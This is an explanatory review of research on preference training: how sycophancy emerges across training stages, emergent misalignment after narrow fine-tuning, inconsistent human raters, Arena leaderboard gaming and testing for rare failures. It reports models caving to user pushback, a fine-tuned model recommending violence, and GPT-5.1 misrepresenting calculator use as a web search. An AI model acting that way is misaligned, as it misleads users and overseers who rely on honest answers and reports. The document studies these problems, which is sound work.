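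However, when the user objected during a conversation by writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the result was different. Base models mostly kept their answers, while the fully trained models usually gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. If the user named an alternative, models that had been through any training stage after pretraining switched to it 61% to 100% of the time. Most of them gave up firm answers almost as readily as doubtful ones, which looks more like compliance than reassessing the evidence.

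Tülu 3 abandoned its answers most often after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then made this less frequent, as in the other two studies. OLMo 2 did so more often after each stage of training. A model can therefore start abandoning its answers without preference training, but preference training can make the problem worse.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, likewise found that misleading hints sway base models much less than the models trained from them. Their "alignment tuning" covers everything after pre-training, so supervised fine-tuning could still play a large role. The finding is harder to reconcile with the SycEval results, in which all three base models had the highest scores in their families. Base models are difficult to test in conversation because they have not learned to converse.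 Yao's team had to leave out OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter, and Yang's had to filter out responses in which base models invented further questions.

### What the theory leaves open

A small average effect is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theorem, which predicts whether agreement will rise or fall but not the typical size of the change. Their reward models favoured agreement on only some prompts, so one would expect a mixture of increases and decreases.

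The theory also shows why a small rise in score may reflect a large training effect. On the opinion test, preference training raised Tülu 3's agreement by 7.2 percentage points, from 84.8% to 92.0%. If we treat the questions as alike, this multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.1, which would take a model that started at 50% to 67%. Supervised fine-tuning came first and had already produced most of the possible rise, so comparing the stages by percentage points gives it more of the credit.

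However, the theorem doesn't cover what happened in OLMo 3, because it treats each prompt separately and OLMo 3 became more sycophantic in a kind of conversation that its preference data hardly contained. When the data did include a false premise, the preferred response usually rejected it.

Supervised fine-tuning may also pass on the effects of earlier preference training. Much of the data that Yang and colleagues examined came from leading models that had already been through preference training. A small model that imitates those responses could inherit their sycophancy without any preference training. As a first check, the team scored a set of human-written responses, which activated the sycophantic direction less than either kind of training data. This is consistent with inheritance but doesn't establish it, because human writing differs from a chatbot's in many other ways.

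All the models in these stage-by-stage comparisons had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues tested base and final models of up to 72 billion, and found at every size that a claim in the prompt swayed the models and that the final models were firmer than the base models. But larger models with a checkpoint for every stage are rare, and leading companies publish neither their checkpoints nor their data. These companies also combine many rewards, some from real users. The GPT-4o update suggests that changing those rewards can have a large effect on a leading model, so the small average effects found in open models may not apply to leading ones.

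### When narrow training spreads

Supervised fine-tuning can change behaviour much more than these examples suggest. In a paper that *Nature* published in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it in other models by training them on bad medical advice and other narrow sets of examples.

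The dispute in 2026 was over how to measure misalignment. Most studies ask the model a small set of open questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and have a language model judge the answers. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules, and the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. A similar rate after training on insecure code would therefore not show that the harmful content caused it.

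Gupta, Nutter and colleagues were also concerned about lost capability. Fine-tuning on narrow data can make a model forget some of what it learned earlier, and a confused model may give bad advice without any change in its tendencies. They accept that some studies, including Betley's, checked a few capability benchmarks and found little decline, but they consider these checks too narrow. They don't claim that emergent misalignment is an illusion.

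A group that included three of the same researchers then built a benchmark to separate the two. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the problem. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out any question on the subject of the training data. If *r₀* is the rate of a misbehaviour before training and *r₁* the rate afterwards, the score is

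(r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀),

the share of the possible increase that actually happened. A rise from 10% to 37% scores 0.30.

The average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B. When the team trained the models on the same prompts with good responses, the scores stayed close to zero, so the bad responses caused the change. But the good responses were also ordinary, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from training on responses that are merely odd.

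Lost capability could explain some of the results, but probably not most of them. Ministral 3 14B lost an average of 6.7 points across three benchmarks of science knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, so its high score is hard to interpret. Gemma 3 4B lost nearly as much but scored only 0.217. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-highest score, 0.306, and lost just 1.7 points.

A single misalignment rate also missed a lot of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour.

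The capability benchmarks did not detect a loss of coherence in Qwen3-8B. Its score on them rose by one point after training, but the share of its responses that were coherent fell by 26.5 points. Domingues and colleagues excluded incoherent responses before they counted misbehaviour, so the model's misbehaviour score of 0.236 covers only its coherent responses.

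## How consistent are human preferences, and what happens when they conflict?

Preference training starts from records of which response people chose, which developers usually treat as evidence of what people want. But raters often disagree, and the same rater may choose differently on another day. Developers have to decide whose preferences the model should follow when people want different things, and they may need a better way of asking when one person's choices change from day to day.

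The rate at which two raters agree doesn't show whether they have different tastes or are each inconsistent. Suppose two raters have the same leanings, and each chooses response A over response B 80% of the time. They will agree 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. Each would also agree with herself 68% of the time if she answered twice without remembering her first answer. So 68% agreement between people is a sign of different tastes only if each person agrees with herself more often than that.

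### Disagreement between people

When choosing between two responses, human raters agree more often than the 50% expected by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites 77% agreement between researchers and their paid raters in one early project. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found about 70% agreement between human annotators and experts, and about 64% between AI annotators and experts. In *TaP* (2025), human agreement was close to 80%, while different language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. The models may share the same biases, so their closer agreement doesn't make them better judges.

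*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why people disagree, using the individual judgements behind two public datasets that had originally included only the combined verdicts. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers used these scores to infer each person's preferences for about 12,000 pairs. Agreement beyond chance was low, with a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

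The team called a pair of responses diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures look high partly because each pair has several raters. If four people all preferred the same response but each randomly chose the other by mistake 10% of the time, 34% of pairs would still have a split vote. However, in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred opposite responses, which is harder to explain as random mistakes.

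The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and listed the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
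| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing because the task is beyond the model | 4% | 4% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. A rater can reasonably prefer the short one. Another user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described such a server, while the other imitated its command prompt, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

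The researchers inferred these causes without asking the raters, and agreed with each other only moderately when they independently labelled the same pairs (kappa of 0.58 and 0.59). A difference in length also doesn't prove that the raters have stable preferences, since the same person might want detail in the morning and brevity in the afternoon.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that people can be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with each other. Participants rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters was low for similarity of meaning (0.33, where 1 is perfect) and better for similarity of form (0.61). When the same person saw a pair again in the opposite order, their rating never changed by more than one point. However, participants were judging similarity rather than preference, and allowing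 a one-point change on a five-point scale is a loose test of consistency.

People's backgrounds explain some of their disagreement. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Those with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while more educated people tended to give lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. A developer therefore couldn't predict much about a person's judgements from their age, education and politics.

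### The same person, asked again

Few preference datasets include the same person making the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses to questions they had previously asked. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of their judgements without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, which is the rate expected from raters who choose one response 80% of the time and the other 20%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called the response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

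These figures are rough because they come from ten people, some of whom may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Still, the weaker preferences were unstable enough that the researchers used only the strong ones to test their reward model.

People's stated preferences also depend on how they are asked. The survey of RLHF cites a finding that people's scores for individual responses often conflict with their rankings of the same responses. Collecting scores instead of rankings could therefore produce a different reward model, even with the same raters.

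Survey researchers have known about this kind of instability for decades. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave answers with little relation to their earlier ones. He took this to mean that many of them had no opinion on the subject and answered anyway.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data has the same problem. In PRISM, the collection of chatbot judgements, they found 44 cases in which one person gave identical responses from the same model scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person said "Hello" to a chatbot three times, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

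They sorted the 44 cases into four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because the task requires it | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgement on the spot from whatever seems important at the time | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
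| Measurement artifact | The person misunderstands the task or doesn't read carefully | A response that merely repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view that is not fully settled | A response agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each category differently. They would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, because no analysis can recover a preference that doesn't exist. They would design a better question for constructed preferences, which do contain some information. The person who scored the Kanye answer, for example, may have admired its balance one day and disliked its evasiveness the next. For measurement artifacts, the researchers would correct the task or screen the raters, and they would use genuine preferences for training.

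Non-attitudes make up 57% of the table. The team chose these 44 cases because their scores were inconsistent, so the percentage doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in human feedback generally, or how often people score a response consistently. The sorting also depends on the researchers' reading of each exchange. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they could think of no reason to prefer one greeting to another, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk in that category. But a person might have scored a greeting in comparison with the other responses on the screen.

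### Different words for the same request

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that were close in meaning. They found seven pairs and judged three of them equivalent. There were 281 cases in which the same person rated both prompts in an equivalent pair. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

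That person's ratings are hard to defend, but the other pairs are less clearly equivalent. One matches a question about which degrees are common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs with one about where its chief executive went to college. Some people may reasonably find the second question more intrusive because it is about one individual. With only three pairs, one poorly matched pair could account for much of the 16.7%.

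In each of the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, the rater scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One rater gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic story in which they abuse it for days.

### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

To measure the effect on combined judgements, Ghafouri and colleagues first grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They then defined a rater's inconsistency on a theme as

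variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of a random set of the rater's scores.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. The team then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

The paper reports that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this figure is probably too high. According to its appendix, the verdict flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent raters voted. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure appears to be the sum of two separate experiments.

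Both figures are probably higher than a developer would see in ordinary data, because Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline prompts, where a small shift in the average can change the verdict.

The measure of inconsistency is also doubtful. The prompts within a theme range from mild to dangerous, so a careful rater should give them different scores. Yet someone who gives 95 to every prompt about self-harm counts as more consistent than someone who scores a request for prevention advice differently from a request for methods. Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, which may partly explain why the "consistent" raters looked stricter. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but they are weak evidence that one group's judgements were better.

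For the same reason, removing raters to clean the data also biases the results. In this case it would make the combined verdicts stricter, and a developer might mistake the change for an improvement in quality.

### Does the noise average out?

Developers could reply that no single answer matters much because they combine thousands. If each rater independently chooses the better of two responses 70% of the time, a majority of 11 raters will choose it 92% of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, provides some support. It repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated people's overall preferences from each half. The reliability of these estimates was 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, so the combined preferences were highly repeatable.

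A repeatable result can still be wrong. If most raters choose the more flattering response, it will win in both halves of the data. Suppose each rater independently chooses the better response only 40% of the time because the worse one is more pleasant. A majority vote among 11 raters will choose the better response about 25% of the time, so adding raters makes the result less accurate.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that averaging does work under certain conditions. They treat a person's benefit from a response as the average benefit plus a deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response (and meet a mild technical condition), unlimited comparisons will rank the responses correctly by average benefit. Random slips might meet these conditions, but a preference for long answers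 wouldn't, because it raises the scores of only some responses.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that averaging labels assumes they all reflect the same stable preferences, but a change in the raters' own state could change those preferences. Developers usually couldn't check for this afterwards, because preference datasets rarely record the raters' state.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one, probably reflect stable preferences. Their argument supports repeating some questions to measure inconsistency, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting raters by consistency leads to a better reward model.

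Repeating questions is fairly cheap. The team suggests repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. A developer could then see how often raters change their minds and on which kinds of question. Repeating questions can't identify a rater who consistently misunderstands the task, since that rater will give the same answer both times.

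### One reward for everyone

Developers would still face conflicts between raters even if each rater were perfectly consistent. For example, one person might rank three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

A reward model can't represent this circle, because it gives each response a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula fits best when every response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B and one third of those with C, so if raters compare each pair equally often, A wins half overall, as do B and C. The best fit therefore gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. Preference training would leave the three responses in the same proportions as in the starting model,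 as if the raters had expressed no preference.

Strength of feeling can disappear in a similar way. Suppose 60% of people mildly prefer A, 40% strongly prefer B, and everyone always chooses the response they prefer. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so its reward is higher by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, training raises A's share to 60% when the penalty for moving away from that model has a weight of 1, and to 88% when the weight is 0.2. Yet if A is worth one unit to each person who prefers it and B is worth ten units to each person who prefers it, the average benefit across everyone is 0.6 units for A and 4 for B.

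Some inconsistency would help here, because people who barely care which response they get may fairly often choose the one they like less. If the 60% choose A only 55% of the time, while the 40% choose B 95% of the time, B wins 65% of all comparisons and gets the higher reward. A developer who removed every inconsistent rater would lose this evidence of how much people care.

Reward models score pairs of responses that divide raters much like pairs where raters agree on a winner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's scores and measured the average difference between the rewards it gave the two responses in a pair. The difference was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were strongly divided and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. They also tried using a small difference in reward to identify divided pairs, but every ordinary reward model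 did slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49.

### The effect of the other options

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. They give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so preference training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

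When raters compare all pairs of responses equally often, the fitted rewards provably rank the responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other responses. This ranking can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer A.

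| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Response A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, but B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted reward for B is therefore about 0.3 higher than for A. Without C in the comparisons, A's reward would be 0.41 higher than B's. The response the model learns to give can thus depend on whether the comparisons include a response that nobody ranks first.

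Borda counts also give raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. Raters who don't know what else is in the dataset would find this difficult, but an organised group of users might manage it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, any method that uses such comparisons to rank options by average benefit will get the order wrong for some population.

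### A range of rewards

Their remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each response, so that developers can see where people disagree. In one version, the reward model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some people love and others hate gets a large s.

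Developers can then avoid divisive responses by training on the low end of each reward distribution, such as the reward that a response exceeds 99% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. A response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 would score −0.33, and one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would score 0.53, so training would favour the less popular but less divisive response.

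One study used Anthropic's public preference data, in which raters favoured helpful responses in one set of comparisons and harmless responses in another. A reward model trained on both sets has no information about which instruction the raters were following. The study measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to get around refusals.

| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
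|---|---|---|
| Helpful data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of a distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of a distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the low end of the distribution, since the distribution alone didn't help. That caution might also count against information about Pell Grants, which divides people too. The experiment tested only reward models and didn't train a chatbot on them.

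Zhang, Wang and colleagues improved the method by using every rater's answer, including ties and the strength of each preference. Their reward models predicted individual choices about as well as ordinary ones and identified divided pairs with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65, which is better than guessing but would still miss many conflicts. This is partly because three to five raters are too few to show whether opinion is split 60:40 or 90:10. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses, which shows the split much more clearly but costs far more per response.

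Yan and colleagues instead use distributions to protect against mistakes in the reward model. Their reward model makes several estimates of each reward, and training maximises a weighted average of the results under the most confident estimate and the worst one. They report better benchmark scores than with standard RLHF. The method may do little for a minority whose preferences are estimated correctly but outweighed by the majority's.

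### Written principles and automatic checks

Raters sometimes disagree because they understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. A developer can instead ask about separate written principles, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. The survey of RLHF describes a proposal of this kind, in which raters give a preference for each written rule. The reward model is then trained on preferences that are each tied to a known standard.

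Principles also have weaknesses. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never thought about, and that "AI should be honest" might win more or less support than "AI should not deceive users". When principles conflict, the developer still has to decide what to do. Raters may agree that one response is more informative but less kind than another, and still disagree about which is better.

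Verifiable rewards avoid the problem when a program can check the answer, because a software test gives the same result whoever runs it. They could settle some disagreements caused by factual errors. But no program can check how long an answer about necklaces should be, and developers still rely on human judgement for much of their safety training.

### How much benefit can one model lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly training on comparisons can serve a varied population. They assume that each user gets a benefit *u* between 0 and 1 from each response and prefers *x* to *y* with probability

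σ(k(u(x) − u(y))),

where a larger *k* means that users choose more reliably. They define distortion as the highest average benefit that any model could provide, divided by the average benefit from the trained model, in the worst case. A perfect method has a distortion of 1.

In an example with *k* = 5, one user in five gets a benefit of 1 from response A and nothing from any other response. Everyone else gets nothing from A and 0.1 from each other response. The minority choose A 99% of the time, and the majority choose it 38% of the time because they don't care much. Every response, including A, therefore wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, even though the average benefit is 0.20 from A and only 0.08 from any other response.

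If each user gives only one comparison, a developer can't discover that the same people keep choosing A. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ),

which is 2.53 for *k* = 5. Standard RLHF and DPO can do considerably worse. When training has to keep the model close to its starting point, their worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with *k*.

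Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats more than half the time, without assigning a reward to each response. For the three people whose preferences form a cycle, it would give each response a third of the time. It still favours the choice of a consistent majority, so the 40% who strongly preferred B would get A every time if nothing held the model close to its starting point.

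These are constructed worst cases, and the typical loss may be much smaller. One way to reduce the loss is to give different groups of users different mixtures. If half of all users want one response and half want another, a single mixture can satisfy people only half the time on average, while a model that knows which group a user belongs to can satisfy everyone. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for this that also works when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so it got about 93% of the benefit of its own best mixture instead of 78%.

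Developers can also tailor predictions to individual raters, and Li and colleagues found that doing so improved predictions of harm ratings. But this approach requires stable preferences, because a model fitted to the ratings of someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 would mostly learn noise. Coffee is also an easy case for tailoring, since nobody's favourite is incorrect. On factual questions, a chatbot that learned to satisfy each group might just confirm what the group already believed.

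### Chatbot Arena

Developers also use preferences to compare whole models. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better response. The operators fit the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes, giving each model a single reward, and rank the models by reward.

The ranking is direct evidence of what visitors vote for but weaker evidence of accuracy, which visitors may not be able to check, although in 2024 the scores correlated with general capability at 0.62. It also combines votes from people who want poems with votes from people who want code. Gölz and colleagues point out that the Borda results therefore apply to Arena, and the top model might benefit users less on average than one ranked below it. If A, B and C in the earlier table were models, B would rank above A because B always beats C, even though most visitors preferred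 A.

The ranking can also depend on which models are paired most often. Arena shows new and highly ranked models more frequently, and Gölz and colleagues prove that some ways of choosing pairs could make the gap in benefit arbitrarily large. LMArena says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That may be a good reason, but the choice of pairs can still affect the ranking.

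Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge instead of human voters, which can hide disagreement altogether. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave a judge model the instructions from an automated version of Arena. The judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided human raters, and in 73.1% of the pairs with a clear human favourite. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, another benchmark with an automatic judge. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always favoured the response that complied. A model that refuses such requests will score lower for following a policy that many people support.

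The best-known criticism of Arena is about how companies use it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. One company had tested 27 versions. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest of 27 will be about 10 points too high on average.

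The operators replied that some of the paper's claims had no evidence behind them. They also said they publish a score only for the model a company releases, so a company can't simply report its best test result. This policy would remove the element of luck if the published score came entirely from votes cast after the company chose which model to release.

The programmer Simon Willison objected that the reply doesn't address the main problem, which is companies' incentive to submit dozens of versions and release whichever scores highest. Fresh votes wouldn't remove that incentive, because the winning version may really be better at attracting votes. It could attract them with more accurate answers or with longer, more flattering ones, and the score would be the same.

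## How much can passed tests show about rare failures?

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) remarked in *Notes on Structured Programming* that program testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He explains in *Structured programming* that this is because most programs have far too many possible inputs for a sample to prove them correct.

Passed tests can rule out failures if they cover every possible input, which *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out is possible when the number of inputs is finite. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) applies this idea to language models by finding the largest problem size up to which a model makes no errors. However, the result for Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 26 to 43 depending on the wording of the prompt. Nobody can try every message that a person might send to a chatbot, so developers have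 to rely on samples, which can't rule out failures but can put an upper limit on how common they are likely to be.

### The limit from clean tests

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of its uses, and a tester runs *n* independent tests. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

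(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any failure rate above this limit would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below it. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the limit is roughly 3/n.

A model that passes ten thousand tests without a failure could still fail 0.03% of the time. If people use it a billion times a day, that could mean 300,000 failures a day.

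| Clean tests | Highest failure rate allowed | Failures per billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29.5 million |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show this. To be reasonably confident that a model fails no more than once a day on average, a tester needs to run three times as many tests as the model has daily uses, without a failure.

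A single failure in 10,000 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.03% to 0.047%. The general version of this limit, for any number of failures, is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies to language models that act as judges. Estimating a rare failure rate takes even more tests than setting an upper limit on it. About 300,000 tests without a failure would limit the rate to one in 100,000, but Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate would take about 10 million samples.

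### Four doubtful assumptions

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real uses, that they are independent, that the model stays the same, and that the tester recognises every failure. All four assumptions are doubtful for language models, even if the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

Tests often differ from real use, and small differences in wording can matter a great deal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 309 harmful requests and had another model reword each one 25 times. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently". That was the worst of the 25 rewordings, but a test that included only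 the original request would have missed the problem.

OpenAI brings its tests closer to real use by replaying recent conversations and having a new model write the next response. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the rates of unwanted behaviour in these simulations with the rates after release. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by roughly ten times more. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour just below that rate could still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. People may also use a new model differently from the old one, which would make past conversations unrepresentative.

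Test results aren't independent if the tester repeats questions. Suppose the model always fails on 1% of the questions people ask and never on the rest. A tester who asks 100 questions 100 times each gets 10,000 results, but still has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no failures, the same as if they had asked each question once.

Real failures can cluster around particular inputs. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several GSM8K questions by changing the names and numbers. One question asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. In 82% of the versions that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b got wrong, 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. The model made these mistakes so consistently that taking a majority vote over its answers did not remove them.

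Developers also often retrain their models or edit the models' instructions, and either change can introduce a failure that the old model didn't have. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. OpenAI found that replaying conversations would have revealed this fault before release, but tests on the previous model could not have revealed it, however many that model passed.

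Finally, the result depends on how well the judge recognises failures, and with thousands of responses the judge is usually another language model. If the judge catches only half of all failures, 10,000 tests with no detected failures could still mean a true failure rate of up to 0.06%, instead of 0.03%. If it always misses one kind of failure, the tests set no limit on how often that kind occurs. A judge that wrongly flags one good response in 1,000 will produce about ten false alarms in 10,000 tests, and people will have to check them all.

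The limit also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a strict definition, which counts only harmful responses, with broader ones that also count gibberish and failures to refuse. Customers can learn very little from a company's reported failure rate unless the company also gives its definition.

### The argument from aircraft software

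Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

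Engineers who fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement may still need an impractical amount of testing time. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

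Progress slows because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a command and control system in which nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures.

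They also work out what an observer with no other information should conclude when a program has run for *t₀* hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

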